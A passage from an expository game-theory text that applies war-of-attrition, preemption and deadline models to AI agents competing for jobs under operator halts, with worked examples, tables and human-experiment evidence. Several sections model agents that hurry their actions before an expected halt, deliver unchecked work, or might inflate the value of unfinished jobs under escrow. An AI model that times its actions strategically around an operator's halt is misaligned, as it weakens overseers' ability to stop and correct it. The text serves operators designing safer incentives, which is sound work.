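Suppose next that the pool can support N agents and that N + 1 are running. All of them know that each of the N that remain will get a prize of 10. An agent now wins as soon as any of its N rivals stops, so the rivals' hazards must add up to c/V, which makes each agent's hazard c/(NV). With 11 agents and 10 places, that is 0.01 an hour. The first stop comes after 9.1 hours on average, compared with 5 hours for two agents and one place. Each agent loses an average of 9.1 points by then, so the 11 agents together lose about 100 points, the total value of the ten prizes.

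There are many more equilibria when several agents have to leave. Levin gives an example with five players and two prizes. All five hold out until one drops out, and two more follow immediately, because which player leaves first determines who wins. In a log of this contest, three agents would stop almost together after a long standoff, with no change in the payoffs to explain it.

In *The Generalized War of Attrition*, Klemperer and Bulow (1999) get a sharper prediction by combining private values with a rule for what players lose after they drop out. In their "natural oligopoly" case, a firm stops losing money when it leaves the market, whereas in a standard-setting contest, each firm keeps suffering until the industry settles on a standard, even after giving up on its own. AI agents could be in either position, depending on whether an agent that stops is still exposed to risk from the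 others.

Levin explains the result by considering an agent that is about to stop when at least two more stops are needed. It is almost certain to lose, so all that matters is keeping its losses as small as possible.

If a halted agent still bears the full cost, halting saves nothing unless it shortens the contest. Agents can then be willing to stop at different times only if one agent's stop doesn't affect the others' plans, so an agent's stopping time doesn't depend on how many rivals remain. If a halted agent bears half the cost, it would always halt early unless halting doubled the remaining wait, and in equilibrium it does. If halting ends the cost altogether, all but one of the surplus agents halt immediately. Those that halt have the smallest prizes, even though each agent knows only its own prize.

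The table applies Levin's formula to three agents competing for one place. Each agent's prize is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 points, and each agent loses 1 point for every hour it holds out. The largest of the three prizes is worth 15 points on average.

| Share of the hourly cost that a halted agent still pays | Mean time of the first stop | Mean time at which one agent is left | Points lost by all three |
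|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Almost 0 hours | 5.0 hours | 10 |
| Half | 0.8 hours | 5.8 hours | 15 |
| All | 1.7 hours | 6.7 hours | 20 |

When halted agents still bear the others' risk in full, the three agents together lose more than the prize is worth to the winner. Shielding halted agents from that risk would halve the loss and lead the first agent to stop almost immediately, without any payment for stopping. The difference would be larger with more surplus agents. The proofs assume that players treat each other alike and reason perfectly about their own chances. The first agent's exit becomes almost instant as the share of the risk that halted agents bear approaches zero. At exactly zero, Levin notes, the model has no symmetric equilibrium.

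### When payoffs fluctuate

So far the running cost has been constant or has changed predictably. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2020), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, argue that the mixed equilibrium depends on this. In their model, two firms earn profits that fluctuate randomly with market conditions, and each firm gets a known payoff from leaving. If strategies depend only on current conditions, there is no mixed equilibrium when the exit payoffs differ and profits fluctuate, however slightly.

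To see roughly why, suppose that job fees fluctuate and that B will move to a better post than A when it stops. Each agent has a threshold, the fee level at which it would quit if it knew its rival never would. B's threshold is higher because B gains more by leaving. An agent randomises only when fees are below its own threshold, where it loses by running and only the chance that its rival will quit makes up for the loss. In a mixed equilibrium, both agents must randomise at the same fee levels. But between the two thresholds, B would have to randomise while A would not yet consider stopping, so the two requirements conflict.

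In the equilibrium that always remains, B stops the first time fees fall to its threshold, and A stays. If their posts are close enough in value, there is a second equilibrium in which A stops at its own threshold and B stays. Neither involves a costly standoff. If this is right, an operator who sees two slightly different agents running at a loss for hours has reason to doubt that they are playing any equilibrium of this kind.

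Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022), in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, reply that this conclusion depends on which random strategies are allowed, and that a costly standoff can occur between unequal firms. Georgiadis and colleagues require a player's hazard to be spread over a range of conditions, while Décamps and colleagues also allow a player to randomise only when conditions reach one particular level. In their example, the firm with the lower exit payoff has some chance of leaving each time conditions touch its own threshold. Hoping for that exit, the other firm stays past the point where it would have quit alone, and leaves for certain only if conditions get considerably worse.

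The strategy is the limit of ordinary random strategies as players see conditions in finer and finer steps, and an agent that reads fees in whole points could use something close to it. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2024) later proved in *Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition* that an equilibrium always exists in a broad class of these games if players can randomise in this way. They also give an example in which every such equilibrium involves chance. So the objection by Georgiadis and colleagues rules out the constant-hazard forecast for unequal agents with fluctuating payoffs, but these agents may still wait.

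The outcome also depends on whether changing conditions affect both players in the same way. In the model of Georgiadis and colleagues, good conditions help both firms. Gieczewski studies conditions that help one player and hurt the other, as when clients drift from agent B to agent A. In the game's only equilibrium, both players keep fighting while conditions are fairly even, and each surrenders once conditions become bad enough for it, without randomising. Either can win, and the fight can last a long time because both have a real chance that conditions will turn in their favour.

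This result rests on assumptions that an operator could check. When conditions most strongly favour one player, that player must gain by fighting on, or the other must be forced out. An advantage must also tend to persist or grow rather than even out. If conditions change extremely slowly, the player with the lower ratio of cost to prize wins immediately, while evenly matched players still wait, though for less time on average than in the mixed equilibrium. Gieczewski's model therefore implies that if two identical agents' shares of the work shift slowly, the first would stop somewhat before hour 5 on average.

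### How long people hold out

Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, tested the private-value theory on nearly 200 people, who each played 20 rounds against changing opponents. Two players shared a market that paid each of them 100 points a second, and either could leave permanently at any time. A player left alone earned 400 points a second. Each player had a private cost per second, drawn at random from 95 to 405 in half of the sessions and from 40 to 460 in the rest. The round had a 1% chance of ending each second. A player with a cost of 250 therefore lost 150 points a second while sharing and could expect about 15,000 points from being left alone, so staying was worthwhile only if the rival had at least a 1% chance of leaving each second.

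In the second half of each session, in rounds long enough to test the theory, the higher-cost player left first in 76% of pairs and the lower-cost player in 18%. In the rest, the round ended before either left. When the two costs were far apart, the higher-cost player left first almost every time. The median gap between actual and predicted exit times was zero. Contests were shorter with the wider range of costs, as the theory predicts, because a rival was then more likely to be able to stay for ever at a profit. It made no difference whether the players saw the cost as a loss while in the market or as income they could have earned by leaving.

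The agreement is impressive because the players presumably did not solve the differential equation that the theory requires them to solve. But once one player exits, we can't observe how long the other would have stayed, so the experiment provides little evidence about players with low costs, who plan to hold out longest.

Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, found that people give up earlier than theory predicts. Pairs of players competed for a prize of 100 points, each with a private cost per second, and watched their losses mount on the screen until one of them quit. Of the 282 participants, 188 played this live version, for 24 rounds each. In sessions with costs between 2.2 and 4.4 points a second, theory predicts that a player with a cost of 3.3 will hold out for about 18 seconds. Estimated holding times were about 18% shorter than predicted, which would be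 about 15 seconds for this player. The players' combined spending was about 21% below the prediction.

These results surprised Hörisch and Kirchkamp because most experiments on similar contests had found that people spend too much. In those contests, a player typically commits to an amount in advance and pays it even after winning. When Hörisch and Kirchkamp had other players set their maximum waiting time beforehand, those players held out only 8% less than predicted, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In theory, disliking risk should make players quit early, but equally so in both versions, so it would not explain the difference between them. Watching the losses accumulate may itself have made players quit earlier. Players did not move closer to the prediction over the 24 rounds. A tacit agreement to quit early is unlikely, because those who met the same opponent six times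 in a row behaved no differently from those who changed opponents every round.

The two experiments suggest that forecasts of waiting time based on private values are about right for people, or up to a fifth too long. They don't test the constant hazard of c/V, because no pair of players knew that they had identical costs and prizes. They also don't show whether AI agents would wait as long as people do.

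The prediction that a visibly weaker player will stop at once has less support. Oprea and colleagues cite a three-player experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman in which everyone knew everyone's costs and someone had to volunteer for the group to benefit. In theory, one particular player should have volunteered immediately, but that player was the volunteer only 41% of the time. An operator who expects a known difference between two agents to end the contest at hour 0 should therefore also plan for both to keep running.

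## Rushing to act before an expected halt

In a standoff, each agent delays a move it would rather leave to its rival. An agent that expects someone else to halt it may instead take its most valuable actions sooner, so the activity the operator wants to end speeds up before the halt.

### One agent and a halt at an unknown time

Suppose an agent works on a job whose value grows by 10 points an hour, so the job is worth 10t points at hour t. The agent can deliver the job once and receive its current value. A halt arrives at random with hazard h per hour, and if it comes before delivery, the agent gets nothing.

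Working for another short time dt adds 10·dt points to the job. With probability h·dt the halt arrives in that time, and the agent loses the 10t points that it could have taken. Waiting pays as long as 10 is greater than h × 10t, so the agent should cash in at

t = 1/h.

Maximising the expected payoff, 10t·e^(−ht), gives the same answer. With h = 0.25, the agent cashes in at hour 4, when the job is worth 40 points. It has a 37% chance of reaching hour 4 before the halt, so its expected payoff is 14.7 points. If h doubles to 0.5, it cashes in at hour 2.

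The growth rate cancels out, so an agent whose job grew by 100 points an hour would cash in at the same time. Work already done shortens the wait. If the job is worth 20 points when the agent first learns of a possible halt, the agent waits only 2 hours, and if it is worth 40 or more, the agent cashes in immediately. An operator who warns of a halt when many jobs are well advanced should therefore expect a burst of deliveries in the first few minutes.

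Anderson and colleagues use the same formula for an investor deciding when to sell during a bubble. The price rises until the bubble bursts, and the chance that it bursts before the price reaches p is 1 − e^(−rp). The investor's expected payoff from selling at p is p·e^(−rp), which is highest at p = 1/r.

A fixed and known date affects a lone agent much less. If the agent knows that the halt will come at hour 10, it can wait until just before then and collect nearly 100 points. The agent in the example hurries because it doesn't know the date. (Whether a random deadline also makes agents more willing to stop voluntarily is a separate matter.)

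### A rival for the same job

Suppose two agents can cash in the same job and both know of a deadline at hour 10. The first to cash in, at hour t, gets 10t points, and the other gets 20 points for work on the side. Here L and F are the payoffs from cashing in first and second, rather than from halting first and second, so L(t) = 10t and F(t) = 20.

If the first agent to cash in waited until hour 10, the pair would earn 100 + 20 = 120 points. But if A plans to do that, B does better to cash in at hour 9, for 90 points instead of 20. A then does better to go at hour 8, and so on back to hour 2, when going first and going second both earn 20. Any earlier, going second earns more, so neither agent wants to go first. The pair therefore earns 40 points, a third of what was available.

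This is the "rent equalisation" in the title of Fudenberg and Tirole's paper, where "rent" means the extra profit from being first. The two firms in their model would both like to wait because the technology gets cheaper over time, but the first to adopt it earns more until the other follows.

The result depends on whether the firms can react to each other. Reinganum earlier studied firms that commit to their adoption dates in advance. If one of those firms jumps ahead, its rival still adopts on its fixed date, so jumping ahead gains little. In Fudenberg and Tirole's game, the firm that adopts second can delay its adoption in response, which gives the first firm longer alone in the market and makes jumping ahead worthwhile. Agents that can see each other's actions as they happen are closer to Fudenberg and Tirole's firms than agents with scheduled deliveries are.

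If a tie is the worst outcome, Steg's limit on what equally placed players can expect confirms this answer, because the smaller of 10t and 20 is never more than 20. The limit holds even if the players base their plans on a shared random signal, such as a public coin toss.

In this example the deadline has little effect on the rush. The first agent would cash in at hour 2 whether the deadline was hour 10 or hour 100. The deadline matters more if the agent that loses the job needs time for other work. Suppose it has to start a smaller job, which grows by 5 points an hour until the deadline T. Then F(t) = 5(T − t), and L equals F at t = T/3. With a 12-hour deadline, the first agent cashes in at hour 4, and the pair earns 80 points. With a 6-hour deadline, it cashes in at hour 2, and the pair earns 40. An earlier deadline leaves the loser less time to recover, so both agents have more reason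 to cash in first.

Both agents can wait if the gain from preempting is small enough. In the first version of the example, suppose the operator gives each agent 60 points at hour 10 if neither has cashed in. This does not stop the rush, because an agent that cashes in just before the deadline still gets nearly 100. But if the job's value grew by only 5 points an hour, going first would never earn more than 50, and both agents could wait in equilibrium. They could still rush at hour 4 if each expected the other to.

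### When both agents reach for the job at once

At hour 2 either agent is willing to go first. The theory needs a way to determine which one does, and a distribution over stopping times is not enough. If both agents are certain to go at hour 2, they always collide, but if neither goes then, each wants to go a moment later.

Fudenberg and Tirole address this with the device described earlier, in which both players can grab repeatedly at the same instant, each with probability α per attempt. Riedel and Steg explain that the device is meant to model what happens in a game with separate rounds as the rounds become very short.

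The formula for α comes from making an agent indifferent between grabbing and never grabbing. When the rival grabs with probability α, an agent that grabs gets B with probability α and L otherwise, while one that never grabs gets F, so αB + (1 − α)L = F. At hour 2, L equals F, so α falls to zero. In that limit, each agent goes first with probability one half and they never collide.

Collisions become likely if the agents learn of the contest late. Suppose they discover at hour 5 that either can claim the job, and that a collision spoils it, so L = 50, F = 20 and B = 0. Then α = 30/50 = 0.6. The agents collide 43% of the time, and each gets the job alone 29% of the time. Each can expect about 0.29 × 50 + 0.29 × 20 = 20 points, the same as from a rush at hour 2, so the agents lose as much through collisions as they would have lost by acting too early. Steg and Thijssen describe the chance of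 a simultaneous move as the cost of preemption.

Many modellers avoid the problem by assuming that a coin toss breaks ties. Riedel and Steg object that the risk of a simultaneous move is one of the main features of these situations. For software agents, the right assumption depends on how the operator has built the system. If a lock gives the job to whichever request arrives first, simultaneous requests can't spoil it, so both agents would try to take the job immediately at hour 5 and expect 35 points each. But a lock doesn't delay the rush at hour 2 if the agents know about the contest from the start.

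Rent equalisation does not always hold with three or more firms. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) gives one reason why their moves may bunch. If the last firms race hard against each other, the second investment comes soon after the first. The first investor then has little time alone in the market, and so less reason to hurry. When this effect is strong enough, two or more firms invest at the same time. Simultaneous actions in a log are therefore not proof that the agents coordinated or that they all received the same news.

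### When agents can't see each other's progress

So far both agents have known exactly what there is to win. In *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011), each of two firms works on its own invention, which improves by random amounts at random times. Each firm keeps its progress secret and can end the race by patenting. All a firm knows about its rival is that the rival has not patented yet.

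Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that there is an equilibrium in which a firm patents once its invention is worth more than a threshold, and this threshold falls over time. Early on, the rival is unlikely to have made much progress, so a firm can risk waiting for a better invention. Later, the rival is more likely to be one improvement away from patenting, so the firm is willing to patent a less valuable invention.

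Their equations can be applied to two agents that each work on a separate job. Suppose that each job improves once an hour on average, by 10 points on average, and that a halt with hazard 0.25 would leave both agents with nothing. The first agent to cash in takes the value of its own job, and the other gets nothing. An agent with no rival would cash in at 40 points, as before. If the sizes of the improvements follow an exponential distribution, the threshold z at the start of the contest solves

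0.25z = 10 − z·e^(−z/10).

The left side is the expected hourly loss from a halt. The right side is the job's hourly growth minus the expected loss from a rival whose first improvement takes it past the threshold. At first the solution is about 36 points, so the rival makes little difference. In the long run, almost any improvement would lead the rival to cash in, so the equation becomes 0.25z = 10 − z and the threshold falls towards 8.

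If each agent could see the other's progress, there would be no patient early phase, and the contest would be over by the time the two jobs were worth a combined 16 points. Each agent would be willing to act early in case the other acted first, which would give the other more reason to act early too. Secrecy slows this down because neither agent knows how close its rival is. A pair that shared its proceeds would do better still, by working until the more valuable job was worth at least 40 points.

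The model also suggests that offering the winner more may not hurry agents. A larger reward raises both the value of what a firm has now and the value of improving it further. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that stronger patent rights make firms patent later when research is costly enough compared with developing the finished invention.

### Rushes in a crowd

With hundreds of agents, any one agent matters little compared with how many have already acted. Anderson and colleagues model a very large population in which each player's payoff depends on the time and on the share of players who have already moved. Waiting benefits everyone until a "harvest time" and hurts them after it. In their terms, players have "fear" if the first to move gets more than the average across all positions in the order, and "greed" if the last to move does. When the middle positions do best, fear produces an early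 rush, after which players move at a slowing rate until the harvest time. Greed leads players to start moving at the harvest time, at an increasing rate that ends in a late rush.

The single-agent example can supply the time part. With a hazard of 0.25, the expected value of a job cashed in at hour t is 10t·e^(−t/4), and the harvest time is hour 4. For the rank part, Park and Smith (2009), in *Greed, Fear, and Rushes*, use a family of curves, one of which multiplies the value by

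v(q) = −q² + 0.5q + 13/12,

where q is the share of agents that have already cashed in. The first agent gets 1.08 times the value of its job, those a quarter of the way through the order get 1.15 times, and the last gets 0.58 times. This might happen if auditors look hardest at the first few deliveries and clients have run out of money by the last.

The first agent does better than average, so this is a case of fear. Just before hour 1, 37.5% of the agents cash in together, and the rest follow gradually until hour 4. The rush is this size because the average multiplier for the agents in it has to equal the multiplier for an agent that moves just after it. Otherwise, some agents would want to join the rush or leave it. Every agent expects 8.6 points, compared with an average of 14.7 if they had all waited until hour 4.

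Reversing the order of the multipliers turns fear into greed. The agents start to cash in at hour 4, and the last 37.5% cash in together at about hour 10.5. Each agent again expects 8.6 points, this time because the agents wait too long. In both cases, doubling the hazard of a halt halves all the times and does not change the size of the rush.

The outcome is worse if the jobs already have some value when the agents learn of the halt. With the fearful curve and 10 points already in each job, about two thirds of the agents cash in immediately, and the others start to follow after a pause of about ten minutes. With 20 points in each job, every agent cashes in immediately. An agent that joins this rush gets 20 points on average, while the last agent to go would get only 14 even if it chose the best moment. Anderson and colleagues call the 10-point case "alarm" and the 20-point case "panic".

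Park and Smith give hiring as a real example of fear. Judges in the United States chose their law clerks long before the students had finished their second year of law school, and law firms hired interns who had not yet started their degrees. Employers who waited would have known more about the candidates but would have had fewer left to choose from. The model also makes the less obvious prediction that rushes out of bubbles are smaller when they come later. Park and Smith report that opening sessions for the Dow Jones index from 1993 to 2003 support this, though they have to use price in place of time to apply the model.

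### What people do

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) used a laboratory experiment to study the trade-off between waiting and losing out to a rival. Several investors watched the value of an opportunity fluctuate randomly. Each had a private cost of investing, and the first to invest took the whole opportunity. Competition greatly lowered the value at which people invested, and the investor with the lowest cost usually invested first. Changing how the value drifted and fluctuated affected people without rivals but had very little effect on people with them.

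In the two-agent example, too, adding a random halt with hazard 0.25 would not change the rush at hour 2. The risk of a halt would make a lone agent act at hour 4, but competition already makes both agents act well before then. An operator who makes a halt less likely may therefore delay a lone agent without affecting two competing ones.

How quickly people can respond also affects how long they wait. Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, compared a simple timing game played in separate rounds with one played in continuous time, after removing the natural delay in people's reactions. As theory predicts, people waited much longer when they could respond at once. A player who can answer a rival's move instantly loses little by waiting, but one who must wait for the next round may lose the whole prize. For the same reason, agents that check on each other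 only every few minutes may be more inclined to rush.

People who rush may also act on poorer information. *Market Panics, Frenzies, and Informational Efficiency* (2020) studies traders who can wait to learn more about an asset but fear that the price will move against them first. Some trade before they are well informed, which makes the market price less accurate. An AI agent might similarly deliver work that it has not checked.

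The clearest evidence of a rush before a restriction comes from American forests. The Endangered Species Act limits logging where the red-cockaded woodpecker lives. The bird prefers old pines, so the law gives landowners a reason to destroy its future habitat by cutting their pines young. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) examined more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990. Owners of plots closer to known woodpeckers were more likely to harvest their trees and cut them at a younger age. The owners were not racing each other for the same timber, so this resembles the single-agent case.

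The economist Hans-Werner Sinn (2008) made a similar argument about climate policy in *Public Policies against Global Warming*, and called the effect the "green paradox". If owners of oil, gas and coal expect restrictions on fossil fuels to tighten, they have a reason to extract more now, while they can still sell it, so emissions would rise before they fell.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Owners cannot extract much faster without paying for new wells and mines. A policy that leaves some fuel in the ground permanently may reduce total emissions even if it increases early ones. *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2014) looked for the effect in the years between the announcement of the US Acid Rain Program and its start. Coal prices fell, as the theory predicts. The paper found some evidence that power plants burned more coal, but none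 that they burned more of the high-sulphur coal that the programme would penalise most.

The limits that slow down a mine may be weaker for AI agents, because an agent with more computing power could do a day's planned work in an hour. The evidence on people is therefore a reason to expect agents that value late gains to rush somewhat, but we can't use it to estimate how much.

### Ways to weaken the rush

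The simplest way to prevent a rush is to halt the agents without warning, because agents that don't expect a halt have no reason to hurry. But this works best the first time. If surprise halts become routine and come every four hours on average, a lone agent will learn to stop and collect its points at hour 4, and the halt will come before then 63% of the time. The agent's expected score is therefore 14.7 points, compared with nearly 100 if it had notice of a halt at hour 10. Surprise halts make more sense when last-minute actions would do harm, as with the landowners, than when the operator wants the work finished.

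A temporary freeze can also make a rush worse. In *Managing Overreaction During a Run*, Machado models investors who overreact to news and may all withdraw their money at once. Suspending withdrawals prevents them from acting on mistaken beliefs. The policy reduces runs in good times but makes them worse when returns are low or the public news is bad. An operator who freezes agents to calm a rush could get either result.

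Escrow reduces what an agent loses in a halt. If the operator credits a halted agent with a share s of its unfinished job's value, a lone agent waits until t = 1/(h(1 − s)) to cash in. With a halt rate of h = 0.25 per hour and s = 0.5, it cashes in at hour 8 instead of hour 4. The operator then has to pay for unfinished work and needs a way to value it that the agent can't inflate.

For two rivals, the operator can hold the first agent's points until the deadline and give a share s of them to the other. The first agent then gets L(t) = (1 − s)10t and the second gets F(t) = 20 + s·10t, which are equal at t = 2/(1 − 2s). Sharing a quarter delays the first move to hour 4, and sharing 40% delays it to hour 10, when each agent gets 60 points. With any larger share, the second agent gets more points than the first even at the deadline, so each may leave the job to the other and neither delivers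 it. Sharing also reduces what an agent earns from its own effort, which could matter if the job grows only when the agent works hard.

The operator could also reverse last-minute actions. Suppose it cancels the first agent's takings with probability r, no matter when the agent cashes in. Then L(t) = (1 − r)10t, and the first move comes at t = 2/(1 − r). The table compares this with sharing, using the original contest for one job.

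| Change to the contest | Hour of the first move | Points the two agents expect in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 40 |
| First agent gives up a quarter to the other | 4 | 60 |
| First agent gives up 40% to the other | 10 | 120 |
| Operator reverses half of all takings | 4 | 40 |
| Operator reverses 80% of all takings | 10 | 40 |

Reversal can delay the rush as much as sharing does, but the agents are no better off, because the operator cancels whatever they gain by waiting. Reversal is also unfair to an agent that would have finished at that time anyway, and to clients who relied on the work. Some actions, such as cutting down a tree or publishing a secret, can't be reversed.

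The cutoff for reversing actions also matters. If the operator announces that it will reverse anything done in the last two hours before a known halt at hour 10, a lone agent acts just before hour 8. If the cutoff is instead the moment of the announcement, agents have no time to act before it. But agents that have seen this once may start to act at the first hint of an announcement.

Hopenhayn and Squintani's result suggests that hiding rival agents' progress from each other would be a cheaper change, since the operator wouldn't have to pay anyone or cancel any work. In the example with two separate jobs, this raises the value at which an agent is willing to cash in from about 8 points to as much as 36 at the start of the contest. However, the benefit fades as the contest goes on, and an agent that can't see its rival's work can't avoid duplicating it.

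## Setting a deadline

An operator can also announce an hour T at which it will stop any agents that are still competing. How the agents behave before T depends on what they expect to get if both are still running at T. In the base case, each agent loses c = 1 point an hour, and the one that outlasts the other collects V = 10 points. We assume for now that the deadline applies only while both are running, so an agent whose rival has already stopped may finish the remaining jobs. The calculations describe abstract players who know T and can read a clock, which language models may not do reliably.

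### A deadline that splits the prize

A lenient operator might divide the remaining jobs equally at T, which gives each agent 5 points. Suppose that agent A is considering stopping at hour t and expects B to wait for the deadline. If A waits too, it loses another c(T − t) points and then collects V/2. Waiting is better if V/2 is greater than c(T − t), or

T − t < V/(2c).

So nobody stops in the last 5 hours. With an 8-hour deadline, each agent stops at the usual hazard of c/V = 0.1 per hour until hour 3, then waits for the deadline. Each has a 74% chance of lasting until hour 3, so 55% of pairs run to the deadline. If the deadline T is less than 5 hours, waiting is better from the start, and every pair runs to the deadline.

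The general theorems in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* give the same answer. Players facing a time limit randomise until stopping is worth the same as what they will get at the limit, and then they wait. Here they start waiting at hour 3, because stopping then is worth −3 and waiting until hour 8 is worth 5 − 8 = −3. The theorems also show that when T is less than 5 hours, the only equilibrium is for both agents to wait. With a longer deadline, there are still equilibria in which one agent stops at hour 0.

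A lenient deadline of 5 hours or more doesn't shorten the average standoff. An agent that randomises still has an expected net gain of zero, and the whole prize still goes to the winner or is split equally. The agents must therefore lose an average of 10 points between them by waiting, which takes 5 hours. The deadline prevents very long contests, but it also stops agents from giving up between hours 3 and 8, and these two effects on the average cancel out.

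### Giving one agent the larger share

The agents randomise in this way only if both start waiting at the same hour. Suppose the operator announces that at hour 8 agent A will get 6 points and agent B will get 4. A then prefers to wait from hour 2 onwards, and B from hour 4. At hour 2, B knows that A won't stop before the deadline, so B does better by stopping immediately. The same reasoning applies to each earlier moment, as it did for the agent whose computing budget would run out first, so B stops at hour 0.

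By the same theorems, B stopping immediately is the only outcome that doesn't rely on a threat an agent would not carry out. The operator could therefore choose which agent stops by promising the other a larger share, and it would never have to divide the jobs. A difference in how many points the agents lose per hour has the same effect. If the shares are equal but B loses 1.25 points an hour, B is willing to wait only through the last 4 hours, so it stops at hour 0.

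An operator should not rely on this, because the argument takes many steps and both agents have to follow all of them. In the volunteering experiment by Bilodeau and colleagues, the player who in theory should have acted immediately did so less than half the time.

### A deadline that punishes both

A strict operator takes P points from each agent if both are still running at T. We assume that an agent can avoid this penalty by stopping at the last instant, and that it then gets nothing more.

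At that instant, the points already lost no longer matter. An agent that stops gets 0. If it runs on, it gets V if its rival stops and loses P if its rival also runs on. When the rival stops with probability q, the two choices are equally good if qV = (1 − q)P, so

q = P/(V + P).

Reaching the last instant is therefore worth no more than stopping just before it, so the agents have no reason to wait for it and stop with hazard c/V all the way to T. With T = 8, 20% of pairs reach the last instant. If P = 10, each agent then stops with probability 0.5, so the operator catches both in 5% of all pairs. Raising P to 90 raises the probability of stopping to 0.9 and reduces the share of pairs in which both are caught to 0.2%.

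| Each agent's payoff at hour 8 if both are still running | Voluntary stops continue until | Pairs the operator has to stop | Mean length of the standoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points (equal split) | Hour 3 | 55% | 5.0 hours |
| 2 points | Hour 6 | 30% | 4.1 hours |
| Nothing | Hour 8 | 20% | 4.0 hours |
| Loses 10 points | Hour 8, including the last instant | 5% | 4.0 hours |
| Loses 90 points | Hour 8, including the last instant | 0.2% | 4.0 hours |

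A larger charge makes the agents more likely to give way at the end, but it does not make them stop any sooner. They also lose fewer points to a larger charge on average, because they incur it much less often. An agent's expected loss is about 0.5 points with a charge of 10 and about 0.2 with a charge of 90.

These numbers depend on the agents having a last chance to stop. Without one, the theorems show that no equilibrium with gradual random stopping exists in continuous time, because each agent would want to stop just before the deadline and its rival would want to wait for it to do so. In the remaining equilibria, one agent stops at hour 0. Random stopping is possible again if the game has separate rounds, because the last round serves as the last instant. This applies to agents that reconsider every few minutes, provided the charge takes effect after their final check.

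A convention about which agent stops at the last instant would change the agents' earlier choices. If both expect the agent with the higher serial number to stop then, that agent should stop at hour 0 instead. Levin applies the same reasoning to a player who is certain to drop out at a known time.

### When the survivor must stop too

An operator that needs every agent off by T has to apply the deadline to the survivor too. Outlasting a rival then becomes less valuable as T approaches, because the survivor has less time left to collect the prize.

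Suppose T is 10 hours and a survivor earns 1 point an hour, after costs, until then. The prize at hour t is 10 − t points, so the hazard is 1/(10 − t). It rises from 0.1 at the start to 0.2 at hour 5 and grows without limit as the deadline approaches. One agent is certain to stop before hour 10, and the first stop comes after 3.3 hours on average. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* describes an equilibrium of this kind in a model by Kreps and Wilson, in which two firms fight over a market for a fixed period. The operator doesn't need a charge here, because running to the deadline is already worthless.

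Cannings and Whittaker (1995), in *The Finite-Horizon War of Attrition*, study another kind of time limit. Members of a population play repeated contests within a fixed period, pairing up again when their contests end, so a long contest leaves a player less time for others. They give partial results and numerical studies of which waiting times are stable, so their work doesn't confirm or contradict the figures for a single contest. Their model is closer than a single contest to the situation of agents that can move from one pool of work to another until the operator shuts all of them down.

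### A deadline at an unknown time

An operator could also keep the date secret and enforce the halt at random, with hazard h per hour. If the agents split the prize when that happens, an agent that keeps running has two ways to gain. Its rival may stop, which is worth V, or the operator may step in, which is worth V/2. For the agent to be willing to randomise, its rival's hazard λ must satisfy c = λV + hV/2, so

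λ = c/V − h/2.

If the operator steps in once every 10 hours on average, each agent's hazard falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Standoffs still last 5 hours on average, but the operator now ends half of them. If it steps in more than once every 5 hours on average, neither agent stops voluntarily.

If the operator instead takes P points from each agent it catches while both are running, waiting becomes more dangerous, and the condition is c + hP = λV, so

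λ = (c + hP)/V.

With h = 0.1 and P = 10, the hazard doubles to 0.2, and the standoff lasts 2 hours on average. The operator catches both agents in 20% of pairs, compared with 5% when it announces the same charge for hour 8. With P = 90, the standoff lasts about half an hour and the operator catches 5% of pairs. So surprise enforcement can slow or speed up voluntary stopping, depending on whether the agents would welcome it. Both effects require the agents to know roughly how likely enforcement is and what it would mean for them.

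Damiano, Li and Suen (2011), in *Optimal deadlines for agreements*, derive a similar rule for two negotiators who settle by coin toss if talks break down. When each is nearly certain that they want different things, the formula reduces to c/V − h/2. They find that a constant risk of breakdown never helps the negotiators overall. The best rate is either zero (no deadline) or infinite (an immediate coin toss). They do not examine a risk that changes over time.

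### How long the deadline should be

When a lenient deadline is T hours away and T is less than 5, both agents run until it arrives and together end with 10 − 2T points, so a deadline of zero would be best for them. The standoff itself achieves nothing, but an operator might still allow some time for the agents to finish a job or hand it over safely.

Damiano and colleagues show that delay can be useful when the two sides know different things. In their model, two players each have a proposal, and they must choose one of the two. A proposal can be good or poor for both players, and each player also gets a private benefit if its own is chosen. Each knows the quality of its own proposal but cannot prove it.

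Suppose A and B have each proposed a plan for handing over their work. A good plan is worth 20 points more to each agent than a poor one, and an agent gets another 10 points if its own plan is chosen. At most one of the plans is good. Each agent loses 1 point an hour until they agree, and if they have not agreed by the deadline T, the operator tosses a coin to choose between the plans.

An agent with a good plan never gives way. An agent with a poor plan would give way immediately if it thought its rival's was probably good, but suppose it is 70% sure the rival's is poor too. If they have to decide at once, both agents insist on their own plans, and if only one plan is good, the coin rejects it half the time. If they have longer, an agent with a poor plan has some chance of giving way in each hour. The longer both insist, the less confident each becomes that the other's plan is poor.

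Let p be this agent's initial belief that its rival's plan is also poor, and m the belief below which it would give way immediately. If b is the benefit of having its own plan chosen, the best deadline in their model, when it isn't zero, is

T = (b/c) × [m/2 + ln((1 − m)/(1 − p))].

In the example, b = 10, c = 1, p = 0.7 and m = 0.5, so T is 7.6 hours. An agent with a poor plan gives way gradually for the first 5.1 hours. By then its belief has fallen to 50% and the deadline is close enough to be worth waiting for, so it holds out for the remaining 2.5 hours and gives way at the deadline. A good plan always wins. Damiano and colleagues call the final wait "stalling".

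With a 5-hour deadline, the agents would run out of time before their beliefs had changed enough for them to agree, and the coin toss would settle the choice. Damiano and colleagues call this a "deadlock". Extending the deadline helps up to 7.6 hours, but beyond that it only delays the point at which a good plan wins.

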